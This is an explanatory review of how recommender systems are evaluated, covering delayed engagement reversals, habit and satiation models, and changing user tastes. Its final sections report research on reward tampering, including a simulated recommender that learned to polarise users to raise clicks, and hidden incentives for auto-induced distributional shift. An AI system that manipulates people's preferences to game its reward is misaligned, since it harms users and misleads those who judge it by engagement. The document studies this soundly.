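By far the best-documented example is a 47-day experiment on 2.2 million Bing users in early 2011, described in *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance* (Song, Shi and Fu, 2013). Microsoft deliberately gave the treatment group an older, weaker ranking algorithm. People had to search more to finish the same task, so the number of different queries per session rose by over 2% on the first day. Sessions per user also rose before they fell, so an engineer who stopped the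 experiment on day three and looked only at usage would have preferred the weaker algorithm.

Over the whole experiment, the treatment group was active on only 0.3% fewer days, and there was no sign that more people stopped using Bing. But most users never saw a very bad result. Song and colleagues therefore selected about 450 queries for which human raters had found a large drop in quality, and followed about 10,000 people who first made one of these queries after the third week. Among those in the treatment group, daily sessions fell by 5% within days and by as much as 20% over the period studied. The share of their queries that looked for a particular website, an easier task, rose from about 40% to as much as 64%, which suggests that they took harder questions elsewhere.

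A short test could have caught the damage by measuring the share of successful searches, which dropped at once. A search counted as successful if the user clicked a result and stayed for more than 30 seconds. Song and colleagues also tried to predict whether each frequent user would have more or fewer sessions the following week. Predictions from earlier session counts were little better than chance, while a model with 60 features, of which clicks were especially important, was right 72% of the time. This counts somewhat against relying on the simplest surrogate, although forecasting one person's week is a different task from forecasting the effect of a change.

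The evidence for the other three cases is thinner. Sigerson and colleagues take the notification result from a 2022 post by Meta's analytics team. The post's title also claims that user satisfaction rose. If that is right, the notification case is the only one of the four with any evidence of what users thought.

Facebook's quality experiment, which the company called the "minimal integrity holdout", gave a random group of users a ranking with fewer quality terms. Removing the terms that penalised clickbait and "ad farms" (sites that exist mainly to show adverts) had the biggest effect. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Facebook document from 2019 for the early result, a rise of about 0.4% in posts seen. They cite a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz for the later decline, but don't say how large the decline was. Facebook presumably made many other changes to its ranking over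 those two years, so the removal of the quality terms may not be the only cause of the decline.

Both versions of the YouTube story come from Cristos Goodrow, who spent over a decade building its recommender. Cunningham and colleagues take the fall and recovery from a book by the investor John Doerr, who quotes Goodrow. Goodrow's 2021 account, *On YouTube's recommendation system*, puts the gain in watch time at 0.5% over two and a half months and doesn't mention an early fall. The same figure is a loss in one version and a gain in the other. That may be a coincidence, but nobody outside the company can check without published data. Both accounts agree that watch time ended up higher.

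### Why quality might pay off late

Cunningham and colleagues define a quality metric as a score for an item that is the same for every user, such as a rater's judgement of how informative it is or a classifier's estimate that it is clickbait. Most of the platforms at their workshop gave such scores substantial weight, and participants generally believed that many of them significantly increase long-run retention. They also often found that higher-quality items had lower predicted engagement. If both beliefs are true, we should expect some short-run losses to become long-run gains, because a quality filter removes posts that people would have clicked on immediately, and the benefit comes later, as they learn that the feed is worth opening.

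The conflict between quality and engagement is hard to measure. A feed that ranks by both will include a low-quality post only if people are very likely to engage with it. Among the posts that users see, quality and engagement will therefore look opposed even if they are unrelated across all posts. YouTube also disputes that the conflict is general. It reports finding no evidence that "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, are more engaging on average, and notes that flat-earth videos get far fewer views than videos that say the Earth is round.

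The public evidence that quality raises retention is also narrower than two workshops might suggest. Cunningham and colleagues rely mainly on the Facebook and YouTube cases, and Sigerson and colleagues cite them for the same two cases. Several people, including Cunningham and Sigerson, worked on both papers.

### Rare overall, but where?

Reversals can be rare overall but common among tests of changes to content quality. Suppose a platform runs 10,000 tests a year and 100 of them reverse. If 300 of the tests concern quality and 50 of the reversals occur among those, one in six quality tests reverses, compared with about one in 200 of the rest. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published the real ones. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence on how effects develop over time is scarce.

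Companies' testing practices also hide some reversals. Teams end an experiment early if the results look bad, so a quality filter that reduces watch time in its first two weeks may never run long enough for watch time to recover. The Netflix study could include only tests that ran for at least 63 days, and even those were too short to detect a reversal that takes a year, as the one in Facebook's notification result may have.

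In all four cases, the version with worse content or more interruptions looked better in the early figures. A company that always decided after a week or two would keep approving clickbait and rejecting the filters against it, and these errors would not cancel out. Its overall rate of correct decisions could still be high, since most of its tests would concern other things. It would therefore make sense to reserve the longest experiments for changes to quality, relevance and notifications, even if two weeks is enough for most others.

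Longer experiments would still measure use rather than welfare, since an increase in watch time after three months is no easier to interpret than a longer session today. The Netflix study does not describe its metric as a measure of members' well-being, and the four reversals were in time spent, activity, watch time and sessions. Of these, Bing's sessions probably come closest to measuring value to users, because people usually come to a search engine with a task and can easily switch to a competitor.

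## How are habit formation and changing tastes modelled?

Longer experiments can show that people keep coming back, but earlier use may have changed what they want. Most of the models described so far leave this possibility out. *Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback* (Keinan and Ben-Porat, 2025) gives a simple example in which tastes stay fixed. Each user stays until the first item she dislikes, and her utility is the number of items she liked, so a longer stay means higher utility by definition.

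That stops being true once past use affects what people want now. Habit makes the next visit more attractive, and satiation makes it less so. In other models, users' tastes change in response to what the platform shows them.

### Rational addiction

The standard economic model of habit comes from Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*. They wanted to explain smoking, drinking and drug use, but they thought people could also become addicted to work, music, television or religion. In their model, a person's utility depends on how much she consumes now, c, and on her habit stock S, a running total of past consumption that fades over time. In its basic form, the stock changes at the rate

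dS/dt = c − δS

where δ is the speed of fading. The stock has two effects in a harmful addiction. One is reinforcement: past use raises the value of using now, so using more today leads to using more later. The other is tolerance: past use lowers well-being, so the same amount gives less satisfaction to someone with a larger stock.

Becker and Murphy's consumer knows all this and plans ahead. She chooses her consumption to maximise utility over her whole life, and treats the future harm from each drink as part of its price. They call someone potentially addicted if consuming more now makes her consume more later, which happens when

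(σ + 2δ) × a > b

Here σ is her impatience, a is how much an extra unit of stock raises the value of consuming a little more, and b is how quickly the harm accelerates as the stock grows. Impatience and a fast-fading stock both make addiction more likely, because they make future harm count for less in today's decision.

The condition is the same whether the stock is good or bad for her. Becker and Murphy count jogging and religion as beneficial addictions, in which past consumption makes people better off.

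Strong addictions have a tipping point in this model. Consumption dwindles to nothing below a certain stock of past consumption and grows to a high level above it. A temporary shock can therefore have a permanent effect. Becker and Murphy's example is the minority of American soldiers who took up drugs in Vietnam and did not stop after they came home. On a video app, a week in bed with flu could turn an occasional user into a daily one, and the platform would record a lasting gain in retention.

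### A habit that looks like success

An invented example, much simpler than Becker and Murphy's model, shows how a harmful habit would appear in a platform's logs. Let Marta's utility in each period be

u = (1 + 0.25S)c − c²/2 − 0.75S

Half of Marta's stock S fades each period, then that period's use c is added, so her next stock is S/2 + c. The term 0.25S is reinforcement, and −0.75S is the harm from past use. If Marta considers only the current period, she gets the most utility by choosing c = 1 + 0.25S.

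| Period | Stock | Use | Utility | Utility if she abstained that period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.03 | −0.75 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.44 | −0.28 | −1.31 |
| 5 | 2.73 | 1.68 | −0.63 | −2.05 |
| 10 | 3.70 | 1.92 | −0.92 | −2.77 |
| Long run | 4 | 2 | −1 | −3 |

Marta ends up using the app twice as much as she did at first, and her utility is −1 per period, compared with 0 for someone who never began. She still returns every time, because a period without the app would leave her at −3. If she stayed away for good, her utility would be −3, then −1.5, then −0.75 and so on, and by the sixth period her total would be higher than if she had kept using the app.

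The platform sees perfect retention and growing use. It would see the same if the last term were +0.75S, so that past use benefited her. The sign of that term doesn't affect the choices of someone who looks only at today, because she can't change the stock she already has. Her use would again rise from 1 to 2, but her utility would settle at 5.

Separating fast effects from slow ones wouldn't help either. In both versions, one extra unit of use today leads to one more unit in total, spread over many later periods. In Agarwal and colleagues' return-visit model, slow effects like these count as value to the user.

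### Planners and people who mean to stop

A consumer who looks ahead may never start the habit. The first unit of use adds at most 1 to her utility. If she abstains afterwards, that unit lowers her utility by 0.75 in the next period, by 0.375 in the one after that, and by 1.5 in total. With a discount factor above 0.8, she never starts. With a discount factor of 0.5, she deliberately takes up the habit. Her use starts at about 0.65 and settles at 1.5, where her utility is −0.75 per period.

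People with self-control problems make plans they don't keep. Suppose Marta gives every later period half the weight she gives today. Her best plan is to use the app a little now and stop tomorrow. But tomorrow gets full weight once it arrives, so she makes the same plan again.

| How Marta decides | Use settles at | Utility per period | Her plan for the next period |
|---|---|---|---|
| She looks only at today | 2 | −1 | None |
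| She plans consistently but is impatient | 1.5 | −0.75 | To use 1.5 |
| She always means to stop tomorrow | 0.5 | −0.25 | To stop |
| She plans consistently and is patient | 0 | 0 | To stay away |

In this example, the amount of use is a poor guide to regret. The impatient planner uses three times as much as the would-be quitter, but only the quitter acts against her own intentions.

Critics objected that a rational addict would be happy, whereas real addicts are often miserable. Becker and Murphy replied that many people become addicted because they are already unhappy, and would be even unhappier if someone prevented them from consuming. This reply fits the impatient planner but not the would-be quitter, who would not object to a lock on the app that took effect tomorrow and would be better off with it. Becker and Murphy contrast their approach with models in which different personalities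 compete for control of one person's behaviour. The two-selves model of Kleinberg and colleagues is one of these.

*Addiction and Present-Biased Preferences* concludes that, in realistic settings, self-control problems are a plausible cause of severely harmful addiction only if people are partly unaware of them. An example is a would-be quitter who believes each day that she will stop the next.

Becker and Murphy proposed testing whether people look ahead by checking whether addicts cut down as soon as they learn that prices will rise. Suppose the app in the invented example announces that it will close for good after this period. The impatient planner would cut her use from 1.5 to 1.25, because she has less reason to keep up a habit she is about to lose, while the user who looks only at today would stay at 2.

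Gruber and Köszegi's *Is Addiction "Rational"?* found that smokers were forward-looking, based on monthly data from periods when American states had passed tax rises that had not yet taken effect. *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking* reached a similar conclusion from a survey of American adults.

But people who look ahead can still lack self-control. In a working-paper version, Gruber and Koszegi (2000) replaced the consistent planner with one whose preferences change over time, and the model still predicted forward-looking behaviour. They estimated that the best cigarette tax would be at least a dollar a pack higher than with a consistent planner, because smokers also harm their future selves. To detect self-control problems, researchers can instead offer people limits on their future use and see who accepts, as Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) did with social media in *Digital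 Addiction*.

### When interest runs out

Marta may also get tired of accident clips. Saig and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, built a model in which good recommendations bring people back but heavy use wears out their interest. It tracks how often a user turns to the app, λ, and her level of interest, z, which lies between 0 and 1. After each interaction, the two quantities change as follows (with r and k replacing two of the paper's Greek letters):

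new λ = λ × (1 − α + βz)

new z = z × (1 + r(1 − z) − kλ)

Here β is the quality of the recommendations and α is the rate at which use declines without good ones. Interest recovers at a speed set by r, and use depletes it at a speed set by k. Ecologists use equations of this type for predators and prey. When prey are plentiful, predators multiply until they have eaten too many, and then their own numbers fall. In this model, interest corresponds to the prey and use to the predators. Use keeps growing for a while after interest has begun to fall, so a platform that tracks only visits will notice the fall in interest late.

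Saig and Rosenfeld let the platform respond to a share p of the user's requests by suggesting a break instead of showing an item. During a break, interest recovers. In the long run, use settles at

λ* = (r/k) × 1/(1 − p) × [1 − (α/β)/(1 − p)]

or at zero if this is negative. The share of breaks that makes λ* largest is 1 − 2α/β. Breaks therefore help only if β is more than twice α, which means that the users with the most engaging recommendations need the most breaks. The next table works out four cases, with r/k set to 1.

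| Quality relative to decline (β/α) | Use without breaks | Best share of breaks | Use with breaks | Items seen without breaks | Items seen with breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2.5 | 0.60 | 20% | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The last two columns follow from the paper's equations but do not appear in it. Use means every time someone turns to the app, including when it suggests a break. In the bottom row, Marta turns to it a third more often but sees a third fewer items. A platform paid for each advert it shows might not want this outcome, even though it would get more visits.

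To apply the method, a platform tries a few break rates on small groups of users, trains a model to predict how each user would respond, and fits the equations to those predictions. Saig and Rosenfeld tested it on simulated behaviour based on a million film ratings from about 6,000 people. The method raised long-run engagement by 5.98% compared with no breaks. A simple rule that imposed a break whenever use passed a fixed threshold raised it by 5.74%, but only with the best threshold, which they picked with hindsight. A slightly lower threshold reduced engagement.

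The simulated users followed the model's own equations, with added variation, so the test can't show whether real people behave this way. Saig and Rosenfeld also assume a close link between long-term engagement and well-being instead of measuring it. Their model has no term for harm, so it treats any user who keeps coming back as well served.

### Accurate recommendations that bore people

The economist Samsun Knight combines habit and satiation in a model published in the *Journal of Cultural Economics* in 2026. Becker and Murphy's theory allows for tastes that people build up through experience, such as a taste for music. In *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*, Knight objects that in the usual version of this theory, more familiarity always means more enjoyment. In Knight's model, enjoyment rises with familiarity at first, then falls as the style grows stale.

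This makes engagement hard to interpret. If Marta skips a new kind of comedy, it may be bad, or she may not have seen enough of it to get the joke. Suppose that a dry Finnish comedy would be worth 10 to her once she was used to it, but only 2 at first. Accident clips would be worth 6 in moderation, but months of daily viewing have reduced them to 3. The platform tries the comedy for two weeks, records 2 against 3, and drops it. Both measurements are correct, and they will stay correct for as long as the platform keeps showing her clips every day. With a better mix, she could in time have enjoyed the comedy at 10 and the clips at 6. (These numbers are invented.)

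Knight calls this a self-confirming equilibrium because the platform's own choices produce the data that support them. Dolan (2026) reports in *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* that Knight simulated two kinds of platform over 1,000 trials. One wrongly treated engagement as a measure of fixed quality and eventually stopped trying anything new. The other modelled familiarity perfectly but planned only for the short term, and it also offered too little variety.

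Adding moderate errors to the platform's predictions made the simulated users better off in the long run. The errors gave users a break from overused favourites and a chance to develop a taste for unfamiliar styles. Larger errors did harm because the platform lost too much information about what users liked. Salvador (2026), in *Highly accurate streaming recommendations can still leave users bored*, points out that a platform could introduce variety on purpose instead of relying on errors.

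Evidence from real platforms is mixed and indirect. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) reports a field experiment on Spotify in which more personalised recommendations increased engagement but narrowed the range of what each person consumed. The recommendations also changed what people looked for on their own, which fits the idea that recommendations shape taste. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) reports an experiment with 8.5 million Netflix users in which better recommendations moved plays from the biggest hits to a larger number of moderately popular titles. This is some evidence against the worry that accurate recommendations make viewing monotonous, but it describes the whole audience. Total viewing can spread over more titles even while each member's viewing narrows.

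Knight's model would be difficult to test directly because it concerns tastes that develop over years or decades, while platforms' experiments usually last weeks or months. Slow signals have the same problem, since a listener who comes back every day for six months may be slowly tiring of everything she hears.

### Tastes that move with what people see

In the models above, experience changes how much people want a thing. Other models represent a person's whole taste as a list of numbers, with a rule for how the numbers change after each item. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) notes that researchers either borrow such rules from existing literature or learn them from data.

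Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) model three psychological effects on taste in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*. Let π be the user's taste and v the item. Her rating of the item is the match between them, π·v. The step size η sets how fast her taste changes.

- Mere exposure means that people come to like what they see often: new π = π + η(v − π).
- Operant conditioning means that people turn towards what was better than they expected and away from what was worse: new π = π + η|s|(±v − π). The surprise s grows with the gap between the current rating and an average of past ones, and the sign in front of v is the sign of s. (The formula printed in the paper subtracts the other way round, which contradicts its own explanation.)
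- Hedonic adaptation means that people return to a personal baseline b whatever they see: new π = π + η(b − π).

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, use a rule from research on political polarisation. People move towards items they like and away from items they dislike, in proportion to the strength of the feeling:

new π ∝ π + η(π·v)v

They then rescale the result so that the list always has length 1.

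To compare the rules, suppose Marta's taste is 0.6 for slapstick and 0.8 for instruction, with η = 0.1. The platform shows her only accident clips, which are pure slapstick. Under operant conditioning, she expects a rating of 0.8 because she has been watching lessons. Under hedonic adaptation, her baseline is 0.4 for slapstick and 0.9 for instruction.

| Rule | Her rating of a clip after 1 clip | After 20 clips | Her rating of a lesson after 20 clips |
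|---|---|---|---|
| Mere exposure | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Operant conditioning | 0.57 | Rises and falls in cycles | Lower than before |
| Hedonic adaptation | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.89 |
| Dean and Morgenstern's rule | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.19 |

Mere exposure gives a similar result to Dean and Morgenstern's rule here because Marta already liked the clips. If she had mildly disliked them at first, with a rating of −0.1, watching 20 clips would have raised her rating to 0.87 under mere exposure but lowered it to −0.56 under Dean and Morgenstern's rule.

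Dean and Morgenstern prove that high ratings are almost trivially easy to get under their rule. The platform can find one item that the user likes slightly and keep recommending it until her taste matches it. The total shortfall from perfect ratings stays below a fixed limit, however long this continues. If there are fewer items than users, people with different tastes drift towards the nearest item and lose their differences, which Dean and Morgenstern call mode collapse. If tastes change this way, a satisfied and loyal audience is not evidence that the recommendations are good.

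They propose that a platform should instead try to leave the user's taste where it was. Always showing the item closest to her original taste does not achieve this, because her taste still moves the remaining distance to that item. Choosing randomly among several suitable items can work, because their effects on her taste balance out. This requires a catalogue with items on different sides of her taste, and her sensitivity to each new item must decline over time. The platform also has to know her original taste, or infer it from her reactions while the recommendations are already changing her taste.

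Curmei and colleagues found a related problem in simulations of mere exposure. They built a recommender that showed only items lying in the direction in which the user's taste had just moved, and so kept pushing her taste around. It beat a standard method on both engagement and the diversity of what she consumed. For users with fixed tastes, the standard method gives the best possible trade-off between those two goals. A platform could thus score well on both measures by manipulating people. (The next section takes up the incentive to do so.)

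The psychological effects are real, but laboratories have mostly measured them over short periods. In one experiment that Curmei and colleagues cite, each additional exposure to a product shape raised its rating by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, but by only 0.03 when the presentation drew attention to the product's unfamiliarity. In another experiment, enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between the tenth second and the end of the first minute. We can't infer from either result how fast taste changes over months of recommendations. Curmei and colleagues don't claim that their equations fit real platforms, and they say that the cycles predicted by their version of operant conditioning have no known counterpart in psychology.

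### Telling the models apart

A long record of return visits is compatible with every model in this section, but it means something different in each.

| Model | What steady return visits would mean | A prediction that could be tested |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tastes | She likes what she sees | A break changes nothing |
| Habit stock | Past use has made present use more valuable | After a break, use is lower and climbs back |
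| Self-control problem | She may be breaking her own plans | She accepts limits on future use, if she knows her weakness |
| Depleting interest | The platform has not exhausted her interest | After a break, visits can rise above their old rate |
| Familiarity that turns stale | The platform predicts her well under its current choices | A rest makes an old favourite enjoyable again |
| Moving tastes | Her taste may have adjusted to the feed | Randomly chosen items change her later ratings |

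An enforced break is perhaps the most useful experiment, because habit and satiation predict different recoveries. In the invented example of a habit, two periods without the app would cut Marta's use from 2 to 1.25, after which it would climb back towards 2 without passing it. In Saig and Rosenfeld's model, her visits would also start below their old rate, but her interest would have recovered during the break, so they could rise above that rate before settling down. A platform would need to follow users for long enough to see that rise. Allcott and colleagues found that temporary payments to reduce social media use had lasting effects, as a habit would predict. People could still form a habit of opening an app while tiring of particular things on it.

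To study changes in taste, a platform would have to choose some items at random and record how people later rate similar and different items. Mere exposure predicts that people will come to like even items they disliked at first more and more, whereas Dean and Morgenstern's rule predicts that they will dislike those items more and more. Curmei and colleagues suggest also tracking ratings over time, which should stay fairly steady under mere exposure even as the content changes, but swing up and down under operant conditioning. Ordinary logs are much less informative because the platform chose items to suit the user's taste, so a match between the two could arise because taste influenced the choice of items or because the items influenced taste.

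Explaining a single kind of content may take more than one of these models. *The Shrinking Sweet Spot* (Di Matteo and Sacco, 2026) argues that rational addiction and competing models each explain only part of why some countries' music stays diverse while others' becomes formulaic. A platform that fitted only one model would probably use it to explain effects that belong to the others. With only a habit model, for example, it might treat a drop in listening caused by boredom as a sign that the habit needed reinforcing, and recommend more of the same music.

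If a user looks only at today, none of these experiments would show whether her habit is harmful or beneficial. Her use before, during and after a break follows the same pattern in both versions of the invented example, although in one of them she would be better off without the app. A researcher would have to measure her wellbeing separately from her app use, ideally after she had stayed away long enough for the stock to fade.

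## What happens when the system can change the preferences it is judged by?

If recommendations change what people want, a platform can increase clicks, watch time and return visits in two ways. It can find items that suit a user's current preferences, or it can change those preferences so they are easier to satisfy. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) built a formal model to work out what a system should aim for when both are possible.

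### A user who can become someone else

Reinforcement learning usually describes a problem as a Markov decision process. This consists of the states the world can be in, the actions available, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and one reward function that scores every step. Carroll and colleagues replace the single reward function with a family of them. Their Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP) has five parts:

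- S is the set of states of the outside world, such as what Marta has watched so far.
- A is the set of actions, such as the items the app could show her.
- Θ is the set of mental states she could be in. Each one, θ, covers everything that affects her evaluations, including her preferences, beliefs and mood.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a moves the world from s to s′ and Marta from θ to θ′.
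- R(s, a, s′; θ) is the reward function that belongs to θ.

Any version of Marta can therefore score any step, including steps that took place when she was a different version.

Suppose the app shows her ten items, each an article or a clip. She starts as a reader. Articles don't change her preferences, but a single clip would turn her into a clip fan for the rest of the ten items.

| | Value of an article | Value of a clip |
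|---|---|---|
| Marta as a reader | 1 | 0 |
| Marta as a clip fan | 0 | 2 |

If each item is scored by the preferences she holds when she sees it, ten articles earn 10 and ten clips earn 18. The first clip earns nothing because she is still a reader, and the other nine earn 2 each because by then she is a fan. The same ten clips earn 0 if they are all scored by her first preferences and 20 if they are all scored by her last.

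The reader would choose ten articles and the fan ten clips. Carroll and colleagues call such a problem normatively ambiguous because no policy is best according to every version of the person that could result. They also point out that the same mathematics can describe situations that call for opposite judgments. If the articles were celebrity gossip and the clips were lessons on bicycle gears, every number would stay the same, but most people would probably call it education when a single lesson turned a gossip reader into someone who enjoys repairing bicycles.

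### Eight objectives, none of them satisfactory

Three of the eight objectives the paper compares need a baseline of inaction. For now, inaction means showing Marta a blank page, which is worth 0 to both versions of her and doesn't change her tastes.

| Objective | Whose preferences count | Ten articles | Ten clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time Reward | The ones she holds at each step | 10 | 18 |
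| Final Reward | The ones she holds at the end | 10 | 20 |
| Initial Reward | The ones she held at the start | 10 | 0 |
| Natural Shifts Reward | The ones she would have held at each step under inaction | 10 | 0 |
| Constrained RT Reward | The ones she holds at each step, provided they develop as under inaction | 10 | Forbidden |
| Myopic Reward | The ones she holds now, for the next item only | 1 for the first | 0 for the first |
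| Privileged Reward | One set that the designer picks | 10 or 0 | 0 or 20 |
| ParetoUD | All of them: no version may do worse than under inaction | Allowed | Allowed |

Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning maximise something close to Real-time Reward, because each click comes from the user as she is at that moment. Real-time Reward favours the clips. In the paper's example, a recommendation turns a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. He rates conspiracy content at −100 beforehand and +100 afterwards, so a system that looks more than two steps ahead will convert him.

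Final Reward is sensible in that people often judge better in hindsight, but it gives the system even more incentive to change their preferences. If the app showed only one item, Final Reward would still favour the clip, because the clip turns the user into a fan who rates it at 2, while a reader rates an article at 1. A satisfaction survey after months of use has a similar weakness if the app has changed the people who answer it.

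Initial Reward seems right when it keeps Marta on articles, but if she had started out preferring gossip, it would keep her on gossip for good, even if she later tired of it. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. The objective also doesn't reliably preserve her original tastes. They adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would hate the life once he had it. A system that optimized for his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though each step would be worth −10 by his new preferences.

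Natural Shifts Reward judges the system by the preferences the user would have developed without it. If Marta would never have discovered bicycle repair alone, the system gets no reward for the lessons. The poet's problem also remains. Constrained RT Reward forbids the system from changing how her preferences develop at all. A lesson that made her slightly keener on bicycles would break this rule, and in most of the paper's examples the only policy left is to do nothing.

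In this example, Myopic Reward chooses articles only because the first clip is dull. If a reader valued clips at 1.1, a myopic system would show her one and unintentionally change her preferences. Privileged Reward works if the designer picks the right preferences, but it was supposed to settle which preferences are right.

ParetoUD is the paper's cautious proposal. It allows a policy only if every version of the person finds it at least as good as inaction, and no other allowed policy is better for one version without being worse for another. With a blank page as the baseline, it allows ten articles, ten clips and any mixture, because with each swap of an article for a clip, the reader loses 1 and the fan gains 2. If inaction instead leaves Marta with the articles she already subscribes to, the reader gets 10 under inaction. A single clip then leaves the reader worse off, so the app may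 show only what Marta would have seen anyway. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction. The example suggests that ParetoUD can also be too permissive, depending on the baseline.

All eight objectives have problems even though Carroll and colleagues assume that the designer knows every set of preferences a person could have and how those preferences change. A platform would have to estimate both.

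### Why looking further ahead cuts both ways

Slow signals such as return visits can guide a system only if it optimizes over a long horizon. If next month has no weight in the objective, a return visit then adds nothing to it. In the earlier discounting example, the gear lesson pays off a month later, so it scores higher than the accident clips only if the discount factor γ is above about 0.983.

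The same patience rewards the system for changing Marta's tastes. If the reader-and-fan example continues indefinitely, articles are worth 1/(1 − γ) and clips are worth 2γ/(1 − γ), so clips are worth more whenever γ is above 0.5. At γ = 0.99, clips are worth 198 and articles 100. If a step is one day in both examples, no value of γ makes the system recommend the lesson in the first and leave Marta's tastes alone in the second.

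Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for cases with two possible sets of preferences and an irreversible, predictable change between them. If the average reward after the change can exceed the best average without it, then making the change scores higher under Real-time Reward over a long enough horizon. In Marta's case, a horizon of three steps is long enough.

A longer horizon also makes more kinds of influence possible, since some take many steps. But it can remove the incentive to recommend clickbait, which earns a click now and loses trust later. A system that optimizes over a long enough horizon will account for that loss. This was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. It works only if the harm reduces the reward, as when disappointed users click less. It doesn't help with a contented clip fan, whose clicks don't drop.

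Rewarding return visits doesn't avoid the problem. If the values in the example stood for visits, a platform would get twice as many from the fan as from the reader. Kuaishou's system, which rewards quick returns, uses a discount factor of 0.95 per session, so it gives future sessions enough weight that this kind of influence could raise its total reward. We don't know whether it has changed anyone's tastes, because its live test measured only use.

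### A simulated recommender that polarises its users

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, tested whether a standard algorithm would find such a strategy without anyone asking for it. They use "user tampering" to mean influence on a user's opinions that serves the system's long-run reward. They count a system as exploiting tampering if it would have learned to recommend something else in a world where recommendations didn't affect people's preferences.

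Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a system that recommends 30 political posts, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a reward for every click. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing posts and a 10% chance of clicking on centrist or right-wing ones. Posts from the opposing side make users more partisan, which raises their chance of clicking on posts from their own side, up to 75%. They built this effect into the simulation, citing field research in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation.

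The incentive is easy to see. A feed of 30 left-wing posts would get about 12 clicks from this user. If seven right-wing posts were enough to push her to the 75% ceiling, they would get 0.7 clicks and the remaining 23 left-wing posts about 17, for a total of nearly 18. (The figure of seven is invented.)

The algorithm, a simple form of Q-learning, found this strategy. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session working out which side the user was on and the second quarter showing mainly posts from the other side, which made the user more partisan. In the second half it showed posts that suited the user's new preferences. It did this with both left-wing and right-wing users, but it couldn't polarise centrists, so it showed them what they liked. Kasirzadeh and Evans saw the same three phases with simulated users who had not appeared in training.

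A crude policy that recommended at random for ten posts and then kept recommending the most-clicked source earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, since the algorithm kept converging on manipulation when a harmless policy would have done about as well. But the simulated platform would also lose little by forbidding manipulation. The experiment shows that ordinary learning can discover manipulation when it is rewarded, but not how often it would be rewarded with real people.

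They suggest that the part of the system that represents the user should consider only the present, and that the system should plan ahead only for other parties, such as the people who make the content. This would remove the incentive they describe, but the system could no longer use slow signals for the user.

### Short-sighted systems can have hidden incentives

Even a system designed to be short-sighted may not stay that way. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied algorithms that change the data they later receive. A news recommender built to predict clicks can become more accurate by learning to predict its current readers better, by making them more predictable, or by driving away those who are hard to predict. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if the system doesn't act on it, and warn that a small change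 in training can make the system start acting on it.

They demonstrated this with a simple game. In each round, one action adds half a point to the current reward and takes a full point from the next round's. An agent with γ = 0 cares only about the current round, so it should always take that action, and agents trained in the ordinary way almost always did. They then trained agents in groups and regularly replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Many agents now gave up the immediate half-point, although each was still learning with γ = 0, because the replacement step favored agents that happened to give up immediate reward for higher reward later.

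Q-learning with γ = 0 also revealed the incentive without any selection, failing in three of five runs. An agent that usually repeats its previous action tends to cooperate in rounds that follow other cooperative rounds, so cooperation looks better than it is.

In a simulated news service, selection made the recommenders more accurate but also made readers' interests change faster and by larger amounts. The audience typically collapsed to a single type of reader within a few hundred steps. Krueger and colleagues tried a remedy called "context swapping", which keeps moving each learner to a different copy of the environment so that it can't benefit from changes it has made. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news service.

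The same reasoning applies to companies that experiment. Suppose a ranking model predicts only the next click, but engineers try many versions over the years and keep those with the best retention after three months. This process selects for longer-term effects than the model predicts. If some versions retain people by changing their tastes, the company will tend to keep those versions without anyone intending it.

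### Penalising changes in preference

A platform could try to predict how a new recommender would change users' preferences and penalise that change, instead of shortening the horizon. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose a way to do this with ordinary interaction logs.

One method starts by training a model on records of what the platform offered and what people chose. The model estimates a user's next preferences from her history, then predicts her next choice by assuming that she usually, but not always, picks what she likes best. The prediction can be checked against her actual choice, so nobody has to observe her preferences directly. To test a new recommender, the platform has it make an offer, uses the model to simulate the user's choice, adds the result to her history and repeats.

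The next step is to score the chosen items by three sets of preferences: those the user would have at the time, her initial ones, and those she would have developed with a recommender that picks at random. Carroll and colleagues call the random recommender's effects "natural preference shifts". The penalised system maximises the sum of the three scores, weighted equally in the experiments, so items score lower if the user would value them only after the system had changed her preferences.

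All the users were simulated. They started with similar tastes and tended to adopt preferences that the feed made easy to satisfy. Users with certain tastes made more predictable choices, which gave a recommender an incentive to steer users toward those tastes. The table gives average totals for systems trained and tested on the true simulated users.

| System | Scored by actual preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences under the random recommender | Sum |
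|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
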